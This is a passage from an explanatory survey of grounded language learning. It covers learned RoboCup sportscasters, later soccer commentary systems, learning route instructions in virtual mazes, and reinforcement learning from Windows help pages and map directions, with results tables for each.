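The new estimates add up to 1.5, so the pass now gets 0.60 / 1.5 = 0.40 of the comment's credit. Its share has doubled in one round, although IGSL has no information about what the comment said. The ball-stopping event loses most of its share because it usually happens without a comment, so the program also learns from events that nobody mentions.

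Chen and colleagues compared IGSL's estimates with the true rates, which they calculated from the hand-marked pairs. They also tried the simpler method of counting how often WASPER-GEN had paired each type of event with a comment.

| Event type | IGSL | Counting WASPER-GEN's pairs | True rate of mention | Number of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ballstopped* | 0.00001 | 0.016 | 0.0002 | 5,817 |
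| *kick* | 0.018 | 0.117 | 0.033 | 2,122 |
| *pass* | 0.983 | 0.800 | 0.999 | 1,069 |
| *turnover* | 0.909 | 0.353 | 0.214 | 566 |
| *badPass* | 0.970 | 0.493 | 0.429 | 371 |

IGSL is very accurate for the three most frequent event types. Commentators mentioned almost every pass and almost never mentioned the ball stopping, and IGSL learned both patterns. Counting WASPER-GEN's pairs is less accurate here because it uses only events that occurred near a comment, and some of those pairs are wrong. Its rate of 0.016 for *ballstopped* amounts to about 93 mentions, but the commentators mentioned the ball stopping only once.

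IGSL's estimates for turnovers and bad passes are far too high. Its estimate for turnovers implies about 515 mentions, when there were only about 121. This is probably because these events often occur shortly before something people do mention. Suppose the comment "Pink8 passes to Pink11" has four candidate events: a bad pass, a turnover, a kick and a pass. Even with IGSL's final estimates, the pass gets only 34% of the credit, while the bad pass gets another 34% and the turnover 32%. A program that considered the words would give nearly all of it to the pass. Since turnovers and bad passes are fairly rare, even a modest amount of misplaced credit raises their estimates a great deal.

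These errors affect the commentary. At each moment, the 2010 system picks one of the current events at random, in proportion to the estimates, and then comments on it with a probability equal to that event's estimate. If the ball stops just as a bad pass and a turnover occur, the system picks the bad pass 52% of the time and the turnover 48%. It then comments about 94% of the time, although people mentioned only 43% of bad passes and 21% of turnovers.

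### Combining the two kinds of evidence

Knowing what people tend to mention can also help match comments with events. In the first rounds, WASPER-GEN produces such poor sentences that several candidate events may look equally bad. Chen and colleagues therefore built a version that multiplies the NIST score by IGSL's estimate for the event type. If a comment matches the sentences for a kick and a pass equally badly, this version chooses the pass, because its estimate is 0.983 and the kick's is 0.018. This version chose the right pairs more often than WASPER-GEN alone.

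IGSL's estimates offer little help with "Purple goalie turns the ball over to Pink8". They are 0.970 for *badPass* and 0.909 for *turnover*, which slightly favours *badPass*, the wrong event, so the program still has to use the comment's wording to choose between them.

### Comments that match nothing

All these methods assume that one of a comment's candidate events is correct, so they match even "Purple team is very sloppy today" to an event and train on the result. Discarding the lowest-scoring pairs could reduce this problem, but a program without the right answers can't easily tell how many to discard.

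Chen and colleagues estimated this from the ambiguous data itself. They set aside some of the training comments and trained several versions of KRISPER on the rest, each with a different cut-off for discarding pairs. For each version, they counted how many of the set-aside comments it interpreted as one of the comment's candidate events. Most comments have the right event among their candidates, so a parser that often gives a meaning outside the list is probably a poor one, although a parser that stays within the list can still choose the wrong candidate. The researchers then used the cut-off with the highest count to train a final parser on all the training comments.

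This made the matching of comments to events slightly more accurate and usually improved parsing a little, but the sentences that KRISPER-WASP generated became somewhat worse. A program has to understand the many ways people describe an event to interpret commentary, but needs only one good way to produce it. Wrong pairs therefore do less harm to generation, and the researchers suggested that discarding them had also removed some useful examples.

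## How well did the learned sportscasters perform, and what did the test leave out?

Chen and colleagues had only four matches, so they trained each program on three and tested it on the fourth, then repeated this until every match had served as the test. They scored three tasks:

- Matching: how often does the program choose the right event for the comments it trained on?
- Parsing: does it turn comments from the new match into the right formulas? One wrong player makes the whole formula wrong.
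- Generation: how closely do its sentences about events in the new match resemble what people typed?

The matching and parsing scores are F1, and the generation scores are BLEU. BLEU works here because the researchers scored each game as one long text instead of sentence by sentence. All scores below are out of 100.

| English | Matching | Parsing | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WASPER | 59.7 | 61.8 | 34.7 |
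| WASPER-GEN | 68.1 | 70.2 | 45.6 |
| WASPER-GEN with IGSL's estimates | 73.5 | 73.2 | 42.2 |

Choosing events by generating sentences improved matching by more than eight points, and adding the estimates of what people mention improved it by another five. Picking candidates at random scores just under 50. These programs match every comment to an event, but about 18% of the comments had no correct candidate, so a program that made every possible match correctly would score about 90. The best of the three programs therefore scored somewhat more than halfway between random guessing and that maximum.

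To get an upper bound for parsing and generation, the researchers trained WASP on the hand-marked correct pairs. They published the result only as a curve on a graph, but they thought WASPER-GEN's generation was already close to the upper bound. That may be why better matching did not improve the sentences further.

Generation also works with a surprising number of errors in the training pairs. WASP trained on randomly chosen pairs wrote better sentences than KRISPER-WASP in both languages. This is because random errors are spread over many wordings, while KRISPER-WASP tends to repeat the same ones.

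The ranking of the programs is less certain than their scores suggest. In 2008, Chen and Mooney found that KRISPER was about level with WASPER-GEN at matching, with an F1 of 67. It was also the best of the learned systems at parsing after three games. In the 2010 results, WASPER-GEN was ahead on both tasks, and KRISPER was no better than WASPER at matching. The event log grew from 10,452 to 10,657 events between the two papers, but it is unclear whether this explains the change. WASPER-GEN was the best at generation in both papers.

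### The same programs in Korean

The researchers ran the same programs on the Korean commentary without giving them a dictionary or any rules of Korean grammar. They also tried replacing NIST with METEOR, a score that puts more weight on matching individual words.

| Korean | Matching | Parsing | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WASPER | 72.8 | 69.1 | 45.2 |
| WASPER-GEN | 75.3 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| WASPER-GEN with IGSL's estimates | 81.9 | 78.8 | 53.7 |
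| The same, using METEOR | 83.8 | 80.7 | 51.8 |

These scores are higher than the English ones, but this doesn't mean Korean is easier to learn. Only 8% of the Korean comments lacked a correct candidate, which raises the maximum matching score to about 96. The comments were also shorter, and one person wrote them all.

The results show that the method doesn't depend on English word order, since the programs also learned Korean, which normally puts the verb last. They are weaker evidence that the method would work for any language, because the programs learned only two, in the same small domain, from text already divided into words.

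### Modelling how a comment comes about

WASPER and its relatives start with many wrong pairs and try to improve them by retraining. Liang, Jordan and Klein (2009), in *Learning Semantic Correspondences with Less Supervision*, instead modelled how a commentator might produce a comment. Their model has three steps:

1. Choose an event. Some types, such as passes, are more likely than others.
2. Choose which of the event's fields to mention, and in what order. A pass has two fields, the passer and the receiver.
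3. Choose some words for each field.

To get the probability that a comment came about in a particular way, the model multiplies one probability for each step:

P(events | candidates) × P(fields | events) × P(words | events and fields)

The last term also covers how many words each field gets. The learner receives only the candidate events and the words of the comment. It uses EM to estimate the rest, accounting for every way the comment could have been generated.

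Each event type also has a field for words about the event in general, such as "passes". A "null" event accounts for words that refer to nothing on the list.

The comment "pink10 turns the ball over to purple5" shows why the structure helps. A simple version of the model, which treated each word separately, matched it to a pass to Pink10. A second version, which could group words, correctly matched it to the turnover but divided the sentence in the wrong places. The full model had also learned that the player who acts is usually named first. It linked "pink10" to the player losing the ball, "turns the ball over to" to the turnover in general, and "purple5" to the player gaining it.

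The full model scored 75.7 for matching in English, slightly better than Chen and colleagues' best program without outside help. The log had no event for comments like "pink2 holds onto the ball". The model often wrongly matched them to *ballstopped*, because the ball tended to stop at about the same time.

Liang and colleagues also applied the model to weather forecasts paired with measurements, where it scored 75.0. It linked "high" to daytime instead of the maximum temperature, because the word appeared only in daytime forecasts. As with "hand" and "sand" in the head-camera recordings, the data contained little evidence for separating two things that occurred together.

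When Chen and colleagues ran the model on their Korean data, it scored only 69.4, below even WASPER, so its success in the other language did not carry over.

The model could match comments with events but couldn't parse or generate sentences, so Chen and colleagues used its matches as a starting point for their own programs. This raised WASPER's matching score in English from 59.7 to 79.3, higher than either system had achieved alone. WASPER's main weakness was apparently that it started by treating every candidate as correct. In Korean, the best score rose only from 83.8 to 84.1.

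### Later systems on the same matches

In *Label Ranking under Ambiguous Supervision for Learning Semantic Correspondences*, Bordes, Usunier and Weston (2010) trained a program to rank all of a comment's candidate events above events drawn at random from the whole data set, without guessing which candidate was correct. The right event is among a comment's candidates more consistently than any particular wrong one, so the program tends to rank it highest.

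This simple method scored 83.0 for matching in English, but the result depended on two settings that a learner cannot choose directly without the correct pairs. Like Liang and colleagues' model, the program only matched comments with events.

Kim and Mooney (2010) trained a model to learn matching and parsing together, using trees that attach the words of a comment to the rules of the formal grammar. A parser trained on the pairs this method chose scored 81.0 in English and 80.8 in Korean.

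Börschinger, Jones and Johnson (2011), in *Reducing Grounded Learning Tasks to Grammatical Inference*, treated the whole problem as learning a grammar. They put a marker before each training comment to represent its set of candidate meanings. The grammar allowed only those meanings for that comment, and training found the probabilities that best explained the words.

Their original version learned word order separately for each meaning, so what it learned from one pass didn't help with a pass between two other players. It scored 74.2 for parsing in English and 71.8 in Korean. Letting all the meanings share a preferred word order raised the scores to 86.0 and 82.9. This version learned that English usually puts the subject before the verb and the object after it, and that Korean usually puts the verb last.

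Börschinger and colleagues also looked at meanings that were new to the parser. One English match contained 81 meanings that never occurred in the other three. The original version parsed 12 of them correctly, so it could interpret some new combinations of events and players.

### What people thought of the commentary

A program can score well on separate sentences and still be a dull commentator, so Chen and colleagues chose a four-minute segment from each of the four matches and made two clips of it, one with human commentary and one with WASPER-GEN's. A synthetic voice read both.

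The researchers recruited the English judges online and discarded ratings from anyone who miscounted the goals, which left about 36 ratings per clip. The Korean judges took part in person and provided about seven ratings per clip. The ratings run from 1 to 5.

| Commentary | Fluency | Correctness | Overall quality | Judged to be human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, human | 3.86 | 4.03 | 3.34 | 24% |
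| English, program | 3.94 | 4.03 | 3.48 | 27% |
| Korean, human | 3.66 | 4.10 | 3.76 | 62% |
| Korean, program | 2.93 | 3.41 | 2.97 | 31% |

None of the average differences in English was statistically significant. This is a good result for a program that learned from three matches, but it doesn't amount to human-level commentary.

The human commentary was a low standard, since judges thought a person had written it only about a quarter of the time. Its quality also varied between games, which the averages don't show. For the 2003 final, the commentator kept repeating the same sentence pattern, and the program was rated higher for overall quality, 3.37 to 2.61. For the 2002 final, the commentator described players' positions, types of pass and the flow of the game, and was rated higher than the program, 4.03 to 3.29.

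Some of the program's success was luck. Near the start of one clip it produced "This is the beginning of an exciting match". The comment fit the moment, but the program produced it because it had wrongly linked that sentence to an unrelated event. It also sometimes failed to mention goals and corner kicks, and listeners would mind a missed goal more than a missed pass. Goals and corner kicks are rare and happen at the same time as other events, so the program had few chances to learn which comments described them.

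The 2008 evaluation was less favourable to the program. Four judges watched two-minute clips and gave the human commentary 4.25 for correctness and 3.63 for overall quality, while the program received 3.56 and 2.94. Before the later test, the researchers made the program less repetitive by letting it choose among its five best sentences for each event.

### What the test left out

The hand-written event rules and formal language kept the range of possible meanings small. There were nine types of event, and Börschinger and colleagues counted only 2,048 meanings that the language could express, nearly all of them combinations of a few event types with 22 players. Their method relied on this number being small because it needed a separate symbol for every complete meaning.

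The formal language could not express where the ball was or how long a player had held it. A short pass near a team's own goal and a long one into the opponent's penalty area had the same representation if they involved the same players. A program could therefore get full marks for "Pink11 makes a long pass to Pink8" without learning what "long" means. The judges also noticed the missing information and complained of long gaps and too little detail.

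The parsing test also left out comments without a correct formula, so it did not penalize a program for failing to interpret "Purple team is very sloppy today", a comment that followed a series of turnovers. To learn the word "sloppy", a program would have had to detect that pattern and form a new concept for it. The programs could attach words only to concepts they already had, and Chen and colleagues suggested forming new ones as future work.

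### Commentary on real matches

The RoboCup programs did not have to interpret video, but researchers have since moved to footage of real football. In *Going for GOAL*, Suglia, Lopes and colleagues (2022) released a collection of match highlights with transcribed live commentary. They argued that unpredictable matches test grounding better than instructional videos or scripted television, where a model can exploit regularities without connecting words to pictures.

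General training on video was not enough for good football commentary. *Commentary Generation for Soccer Highlights* (2025) tested Video-ChatGPT, a general-purpose video model from 2024, without training it on football. Video-ChatGPT did poorly, and a model trained on football did better even before any further training on the new data.

Identifying the players is also much harder than it was in the simulator. Many systems avoid the problem by writing a placeholder such as "[PLAYER]" instead of a name. In *Towards Automatic Soccer Commentary Generation with Knowledge-Enhanced Visual Reasoning*, Jin, Qin and colleagues (2026) developed GameSight to fill in the names. It combines faces, shirt numbers and close-up shots with a record of the match so far, then adds statistics from a database.

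GameSight identified players 18.5% more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google. In a separate study of five matches, three expert commentators identified the right player 96.3% of the time. For most of their correct answers, they needed information beyond the wide shot of the pitch, such as a close-up just after the action.

Live commentary adds the problem of timing. Jia, Dai and colleagues (2026) note in *SoccerNarrate* that earlier live systems may describe nearby movements without mentioning a goal, card or substitution. Missed goals were also a weakness of the RoboCup commentator. The model in *SoccerNarrate* takes in two video frames a second and produces a few words at a time, with a delay of less than 0.3 seconds.

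It learned from 391 full matches, using automatic transcripts that record when the commentator spoke each word. One second of speech rarely makes clear what has happened, so a further stage of training uses longer stretches. For a goal, the model is trained to prefer what the commentator said around that moment over commentary from the same match on a different kind of event, such as a card. Both passages are about the same teams, so the model has to learn which one fits the video.

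This stage relies on labels that give the time and type of each important event, so people still decided beforehand which kinds of event mattered. But when the model commentates on a new match, it receives only the video, whereas the RoboCup programs always received a list of events.

Jia and colleagues tested it on 45 further matches. They used a language model to check whether the commentary mentioned each of 14 types of event at about the right time, allowing 15 seconds on either side of a 30-second stretch of commentary. The new model mentioned more of the events than the systems they compared it with, and fewer of its mentions were false or badly timed.

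## How can a machine learn route instructions by watching people follow them?

A football comment could describe only a few candidate events, so a program could try them all. A route instruction such as "go to the sofa" comes with a trace of what somebody did after reading it, and its meaning could be almost any combination of the turns they made, the distance they walked and the things they passed. In 2011, Chen and Mooney studied this problem using mazes, instructions and traces that other researchers at their university had originally collected for testing a hand-built program.

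### Three mazes and six writers

MacMahon, Stankiewicz and Kuipers (2006), in *Walk the Talk*, used three virtual mazes that people explored on a screen from a first-person view. Each maze has 40 locations joined by hallways. The seven long hallways have distinctive floors, such as grass, brick or blue tiles, and the short ones have plain cement. Wall pictures of butterflies, fish or the Eiffel Tower mark three regions, and some intersections contain furniture, such as a sofa, lamp or hatrack. All three mazes contain the same kinds of things in different arrangements.

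In *Human and Automated Indoor Route Instruction Following* (MacMahon and Stankiewicz, 2006), six people wrote the instructions. Each explored a maze until they could travel efficiently between seven numbered positions, then typed directions from every position to every other from memory, without a map. Their styles varied widely. One mostly listed moves, as in "turn left, walk forward six times", while another preferred landmarks, as in "take the green path to the red brick intersection".

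Another 36 people tried to follow the instructions. They could turn left, turn right or move forward to the next intersection, and the software recorded every action. Nothing marked the destination, so followers had to decide when they had arrived. They stopped at the right place 69% of the time across the 682 instructions that MacMahon and colleagues kept after removing duplicates and empty entries. Chen and Mooney later used 706 instructions. *Following Natural Language Route Instructions* (MacMahon, 2007) expanded the collection to 1,520 instructions from 30 writers, and followers again succeeded about two thirds of the time.

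### MARCO, a follower built by hand

MacMahon and colleagues built a program called MARCO to follow the same instructions. Given "turn to face the green hallway", MARCO analyses the grammar, looks up the words' senses in a dictionary database, and produces a command to turn until a green path is in front of it. It then alternates between acting and checking what it can see.

People leave a lot out of directions, so MARCO also infers missing actions. Suppose the instruction is "Take the blue path to the chair". If the blue path is straight ahead, MARCO can walk along it. If the path runs to the left and right, MARCO has to turn and look for the chair, then turn around if the chair is not there. If the path is some distance away, MARCO must walk to it first.

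MacMahon and colleagues found that MARCO reached the destination 61% of the time, but only 28% when they switched off its ability to infer turns and moves. On the instructions that human followers rated most highly, MARCO did about as well as people, succeeding 84% of the time compared with their 85%. The researchers helped MARCO by giving it grammatical analyses that they had checked by hand.

MARCO relied on hand-written rules for the words and phrases in these instructions. In *Learning to Interpret Natural Language Navigation Instructions from Observations*, Chen and Mooney (2011) set out to build a system that would start with no English vocabulary or grammar and acquire this knowledge from the followers' actions.

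### What a trace leaves out

Two writers described the same route. One typed "walk forward once. turn left. walk forward twice". The other wrote "Go towards the coat rack and take a left at the coat rack", then told the follower to go to the end of the hall. Once followers are facing the right way, both sets of instructions produce the same trace: one move forward, a left turn and two moves forward.

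The instructions still mean different things. If the coat rack were two intersections further away, a person following the first instruction would still turn after one move, but a person following the second would turn after three. A learner that took the trace to be the meaning would interpret only the first instruction correctly.

Chen and Mooney represented the meaning of each instruction as a navigation plan, a formal sequence of turns, moves and checks. The learner receives the instruction, the trace and a description of the maze, but never the correct plan. Chen later named the formal language for these plans SAIL (Steering Action Instruction Language), a name researchers now often use for the collection of instructions as well.

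### A plan with too little and a plan with too much

The system first builds two rough plans from each trace. The basic plan contains only the turns and the number of steps. To build the landmarks plan, the system replays the trace in the maze and adds a check for everything visible after each action.

*Learning Language from Ambiguous Perceptual Context* (Chen, 2012) uses the example "walk to the couch and turn left". Suppose the follower walks past one intersection to a sofa at the next, with a wall ahead, and turns left into a blue hallway.

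| Plan | Contents |
|---|---|
| Basic | Travel(steps: 2), Turn(LEFT) |
| Landmarks | Travel(steps: 2), Verify(at: SOFA, front: WALL), Turn(LEFT), Verify(front: BLUE HALLWAY) |
| What the instruction means | Travel(), Verify(at: SOFA), Turn(LEFT) |

The basic plan leaves out the sofa, and the landmarks plan includes a wall and a blue hallway that the writer didn't mention. The right plan contains only some of the landmarks plan's details, but there are too many possibilities to test one by one. If the instruction could include or omit each of 20 details, there are over a million combinations.

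### Learning words from what plans share

Chen and Mooney avoided this search by first learning what individual words and pairs of neighbouring words mean. For each word or pair, the system does the following:

1. It collects the landmarks plans of all the instructions that contain the word.
2. It compares these plans two at a time. It takes out the largest connected part that both plans share, then the next largest, until they have nothing left in common. Each shared part becomes a candidate meaning.
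3. It compares the candidates in the same way, keeping the 1,000 with the highest scores, until no new candidates appear.
4. It adds every candidate with a score above 0.4 to the lexicon.

Suppose three instructions contain "sofa":

| Instruction | Landmarks plan |
|---|---|
| "go forward to the sofa" | Travel(steps: 2), Verify(at: SOFA) |
| "walk until you reach a sofa" | Travel(steps: 3), Verify(at: SOFA, front: WALL) |
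| "at the sofa turn left" | Turn(LEFT), Verify(at: SOFA, front: GRASS HALLWAY) |

The first two plans share a move followed by a check for a sofa. The third plan shares only the check with either of them. Both shared parts become candidates for the meaning of "sofa", so the system needs a way to choose between them.

This is cross-situational learning, with plans in place of scenes. The score makes it more forgiving than strict elimination. For a word w and a candidate meaning g, it is:

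Score(w, g) = p(g | w) − p(g | not w)

Among the instructions that use the word, the first term is the share whose plans contain g. The second term is the same share for the instructions that don't use the word. Suppose 20 out of 100 instructions contain "sofa".

| Candidate meaning | Plans with "sofa" in the instruction | Other plans | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check for a sofa | 18 of 20 (0.9) | 16 of 80 (0.2) | 0.7 |
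| A turn | 16 of 20 (0.8) | 64 of 80 (0.8) | 0 |

A turn is common in the plans for "sofa", but it is just as common in the other plans, so it scores 0. The check for a sofa scores 0.7 and enters the lexicon, even though two of the 20 plans don't contain it.

In this example, 16 followers also passed a sofa when the instruction did not use the word. This is weak evidence against the meaning, because people often walk past things the instructions don't mention, and some writers say "couch". If the system had measured how often people say "sofa" when there is one in the plan, it would have found only 18 out of 34.

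Chen and Mooney also tried scoring candidates by an odds ratio, but it worked less well. A ratio can be high for a meaning that explains very few uses of a word. For example, suppose a landmark appears in 5% of the plans whose instructions contain a word and 0.5% of the other plans. The landmark is ten times as common with the word, but it is missing from 95% of the word's uses. Its score under Chen and Mooney's formula would be only 0.045.

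### Removing what no word accounts for

The system then uses the lexicon to trim each landmarks plan. It finds the highest-scoring entry whose words are in the instruction and whose meaning is in the plan. It marks that part of the plan, crosses off the words and looks for the next entry.

For "walk to the couch and turn left", the system might use the entry for "turn left" first and mark Turn(LEFT). It then uses the entry for "walk to the couch" to mark the move and the check for a sofa. Only "and" remains, and no entry for it fits the plan. The system deletes everything it has not marked, including the wall, the blue hallway and the number of steps, which leaves the correct plan. Chen's later versions could learn a four-word phrase like "walk to the couch", but the 2011 lexicon was limited to single words and pairs.

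To see how well this worked, Chen and Mooney wrote the correct plan for every sentence by hand. They gave a point for each step of the right type and another for each matching detail.

| Plans inferred from the traces | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 81.5 | 55.9 | 66.3 |
| Landmarks | 45.4 | 85.5 | 59.3 |
| Refined | 78.5 | 78.1 | 78.3 |

The refined plans are almost as precise as the basic ones and recover much more of the meaning. In a separate test in *Panning for Gold*, Chen and Mooney removed the links that record the order of actions while the system learned its lexicon. Recall fell from 77.5 to 68.9, because the lexicon could no longer handle phrases that describe several actions.

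KRISP, the parser-learning program from the football work, then trains a parser using the refined plans as the meanings of the instructions. This parser had an F1 of 68.4, compared with 79.1 when trained on hand-written plans, 62.2 on basic plans and only 38.4 on unrefined landmarks plans. The landmarks plans included most of the correct content, but recall was only 31.1 because they also had so many irrelevant details that KRISP failed to pick out the relevant ones.

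### Results in a maze the system had not seen

Chen and Mooney trained the system on two mazes and tested it on the third, repeating this for each maze. The parser turned each new sentence into a plan, and MARCO's execution module carried it out. A trial succeeded only if it ended at exactly the right location. For single sentences, the system also had to finish facing the right way.

| Method | Single sentences | Whole instructions |
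|---|---|---|
| Choosing typical actions without using the words | 11.08% | 2.15% |
| Trained on basic plans | 56.99% | 13.99% |
| Trained on landmarks plans | 21.95% | 2.66% |
| Trained on refined plans | 54.40% | 16.18% |
| Trained on human-annotated plans | 58.29% | 26.15% |
| MARCO | 77.87% | 55.69% |
| People | not tested | 69.64% |

On single sentences, the system did slightly better with basic plans than with refined ones. Many sentences are instructions to turn or walk a short way, and landmarks add little to those. Training on perfect plans raised the score only to 58.29%, so having to infer the plans was not the main limitation on this task.

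Whole instructions are much harder to follow than single sentences. They average five sentences, and a mistake in any one can send the system to the wrong place. If each sentence had an independent 57% chance of success and one failure ruined the attempt, a five-sentence instruction would succeed only 6% of the time. Actual results are better, probably because some instructions are shorter and many contain redundant information.

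Landmarks help the system use that redundancy. Suppose the instruction is to walk two steps to a chair that is three steps away. With a plan that contains only the number of steps, MARCO's executor stops too soon and starts every later action from the wrong intersection. If the plan also includes the chair, the executor can keep going until it gets there. This is why refined plans did better than basic plans on whole instructions, although the gain was only about two percentage points.

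The table also suggests that weak supervision caused only part of the difficulty. Replacing the refined plans with human-annotated ones raised success on whole instructions by 10 points, but the system was still almost 30 points behind MARCO. Better guesses about the training plans could not have closed that gap, and Chen concluded that the parser-learning step needed improvement too.

Combining information across sentences is hard even for a hand-built system. MacMahon and Stankiewicz examined 118 instructions on which MARCO did much worse than people. The most common cause, in 50 cases, was that MARCO failed to combine information from separate utterances. People also failed on about 30% of whole instructions, partly because the writers had misremembered some of the routes.

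### A faster lexicon

Comparing plans in pairs is slow. *Fast Online Lexicon Learning for Grounded Language Acquisition* (Chen, 2012) replaces this step with counting. Most words and short phrases refer to a small piece of a plan, so the method lists every connected piece with up to three parts and counts how often each occurs with each word or phrase. It uses the same score as before, but builds the lexicon in 157 seconds instead of 2,228. It can also update its counts after each new example without starting again.

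Chen also fixed a flaw in the score. If a word and a piece of the plan that goes with it each occur only once, the pair gets a perfect score of 1 from a single example. The new method therefore ignores words and phrases that appear in fewer than ten examples.

Rewriting the grammar of the plan language also helped. KRISP trains a classifier for each grammar rule, so it learns best when the rules correspond to phrases that people use. The old grammar reached a forward move through a chain of abstract rules, such as the rule that a plan consists of an action. The new grammar added rules that lead directly to a move and so match phrases like "go forward" more closely.

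To get more training data, Chen paid online workers to write instructions for short routes and to follow instructions that others had written. The workers didn't need to know anything about formal plans. For $277.92, he collected about 2,400 instructions and more than 14,000 traces. He kept only the 1,011 instructions that had at least five traces and a path that most followers agreed on.

The method also worked in Mandarin Chinese. After training on a translation of the original instructions, the system succeeded on 58.70% of single sentences and 20.13% of whole instructions, about the same as in English.

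### Learning the plans and the parser together

*Unsupervised PCFG Induction for Grounded Language Learning with Highly Ambiguous Supervision* (Kim and Mooney, 2012) addresses a different weakness in Chen and Mooney's system, which selects one refined plan for each sentence before training the parser. If the system deletes something important from that plan, the parser can't recover it.

Kim and Mooney adapted Börschinger and colleagues' grammar-learning method from the football work. That method uses a separate symbol for every complete meaning, so they estimated that it would need more than 10¹⁸ rules for the mazes. To avoid this, they used pieces of meaning from Chen and Mooney's lexicon.

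For each training sentence, they arrange the relevant pieces in a hierarchy, with larger pieces above the smaller ones they contain. For example, "move, then check for a sofa" goes above "check for a sofa". The grammar allows a large piece to produce any selection of the smaller pieces below it, in any order. Each piece can produce the words that the lexicon associates with it, and a special rule produces words that describe nothing in the plan. The grammar has about 18,000 rules, and EM estimates their probabilities from the sentences and landmarks plans.

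To interpret a new sentence, the program finds the most probable way for the grammar to produce it. It keeps the pieces of meaning that produced words and deletes the rest. The resulting plan need not have occurred as a whole in training, but it must fit inside the landmarks plan of some training sentence.

| System | Single sentences | Whole instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Mooney, refined plans | 54.40% | 16.18% |
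| Chen, faster lexicon | 57.09% | 17.56% |
| The same, with the new grammar | 57.28% | 19.18% |
| The same, with the online workers' data as well | 57.62% | 20.64% |
| Kim and Mooney | 57.22% | 20.17% |

Kim and Mooney's method improved parsing more than navigation. Parsing F1 rose from 68.4 to 74.8, mainly because the program could use lower-scoring lexicon entries that the earlier system had passed over. Success in the maze rose by only three or four points. Kim and Mooney explained that a plan with mistakes can still lead to the right place when the instruction contains redundant information.

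### New mazes but familiar writers

The third maze in each test was new to the system, but it had the same furniture and floor patterns as the training mazes, and the same six people had written the instructions.

In his dissertation, Chen tested the system on an unfamiliar writer by training it on five writers and testing it on the sixth. The version with the faster lexicon succeeded on only 37.71% of single sentences and 5.25% of whole instructions, although it had more training data than in the usual test. Single-sentence success ranged from 16% for one writer to 69% for another. The system could use the language it had learned in a rearranged maze, but much of what it learned was specific to how a few people write.

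MARCO had a similar problem, because its designers had developed it using the original instructions. Its success rate fell from 77.87% on the original sentences to 55.89% on the online workers' instructions, most of which were single sentences. The learned system scored 40.53% on the workers' instructions, so MARCO was still ahead, but its results on the original instructions had overstated its advantage.

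### How much help the system had

Chen and Mooney describe their system as learning by "simply observing" how people follow instructions. It did learn its vocabulary and grammar this way, but people had made the task considerably easier.

The researchers had divided the instructions into sentences and matched each sentence by hand with its part of the route, relying on their knowledge of the maze and on the path most followers took. This reduced the average example from 10.4 actions to 2.1. Without this matching, the system would also have had to work out which actions belonged to which sentence. They discarded nearly 300 sentences that matched no action, most of them statements such as "This is position 4".

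The maze also came as a list of symbols, so the system had no images to interpret. It had to learn that "sofa" and "couch" both correspond to the symbol SOFA, but not how to recognise a sofa. The plan language already contained symbols for every type of furniture, floor and picture, and for relations such as "in front" and "to the left".

Finally, the system relied on MARCO's executor to carry out its plans. The executor used hand-written rules to infer missing actions and recover from some errors. In MacMahon and colleagues' experiment, inferring missing actions more than doubled MARCO's success rate. Chen and Mooney did not test their system without this help, so their results don't show how much of its success came from the executor rather than from the language it had learned.

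## How much can be learned when the only feedback is whether the agent did the right thing?

Chen and Mooney's system learned from recordings of people following instructions, without trying any routes itself. A program can also learn by acting. The general method is reinforcement learning, in which the learner takes actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned high ones.

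A reward could in principle replace both annotations and recordings. But somebody has to decide how a program will detect success, and most of the rewards researchers chose gave more information than a plain yes or no.

### Following help pages

Branavan, Chen and colleagues (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning for Mapping Instructions to Actions*, used 70 of Microsoft's help pages to train a program to carry out instructions on a copy of Windows 2000. A page might explain how to delete a temporary folder, and the program had to do it by clicking and typing.

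The program's state consists of what is on the screen, the sentence it has reached, and the words in that sentence it has already used. An action consists of a command such as a left-click, the button or menu it applies to, and the words that the program takes to describe it. At a typical step there are about 27 possible actions. The program gives each of them a probability:

p(a | s) = exp(θ·φ(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(θ·φ(s, a′))

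φ(s, a) is a list of features of action a in state s, such as whether the words include "open" and the command is a double-click. θ holds a weight for each feature. The program picks its actions at random according to these probabilities, carries them out and receives a reward r. It then changes the weights:

θ ← θ + r × Σ [ φ(s, a) − average of φ(s, a′) ]

The sum runs over the steps of the attempt, and the average covers all the actions available at each step, weighted by their probabilities.

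Suppose a program must follow written instructions to open a folder and then click something inside it. It hasn't yet learned what "open" means, so it gives a left-click and a double-click a probability of 0.5 each. It tries the left-click, the folder stays shut, and the reward is −1. The weight linking "open" to a left-click changes by −1 × (1 − 0.5) = −0.5, and the weight linking it to a double-click changes by −1 × (0 − 0.5) = +0.5. The next time, the double-click has a probability of 0.73, even though no one gave the program the right answer.

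Checking whether the computer problem was fixed was too difficult, so the researchers used a rougher test. If no word in the next sentence resembles the name of anything on the screen, the program probably made a mistake earlier, and it receives a reward of −1. Otherwise the reward is positive, and is higher when the program has accounted for more of the words and taken fewer actions.

They also tried a puzzle game called Crossblock, in which the player clears a grid by drawing lines through groups of squares. Here the program could check for success directly. It received a positive reward for solving the puzzle and −1 for reaching a position from which it could not finish.

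| Training signal | Windows actions correct | Whole Windows pages correct | Puzzles correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a simple rule for Windows, random moves for puzzles) | 28.7% | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| Reward only | 64.7% | 37.5% | 45.3% |
| Reward, with correct actions for about a quarter of the examples | 72.3% | 47.5% | 52.3% |
| Correct actions for every example | 75.6% | 52.5% | 63.0% |

On Windows actions, the program trained with reward alone achieved most of the performance of the version trained on fully annotated pages. Annotating 20 of the 70 pages made up most of the remaining difference.

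How much language the program learned is harder to judge. One of its features measures how closely a word matches the label on a button or menu, so it could find "Internet Options" by spelling and mainly had to learn what to do with it. A player can also solve some of the puzzles without reading the tutorial. A version of the program that ignored the text solved 34% of the puzzles.

### Directions across a map

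Vogel and Jurafsky (2010), in *Learning to Follow Navigational Directions*, applied a similar approach to recorded conversations in which one person describes a route on a map to another. Their language is much messier than that of a help page, with false starts and repetitions. The program received the describer's words and a map of named landmarks, but not the route.

The program's state consists of the current utterance, the landmark it is next to and the side of that landmark it is on. It can go to a particular side of some landmark or stay where it is. During training, a move from one landmark to another earns more reward if the correct route also goes between them, and still more if the route passes the new landmark on the same side. The program also earns reward when the utterance shares words with the landmark's name. This reward is much more informative than feedback on whether the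 program succeeded, because it compares every move with the correct route.

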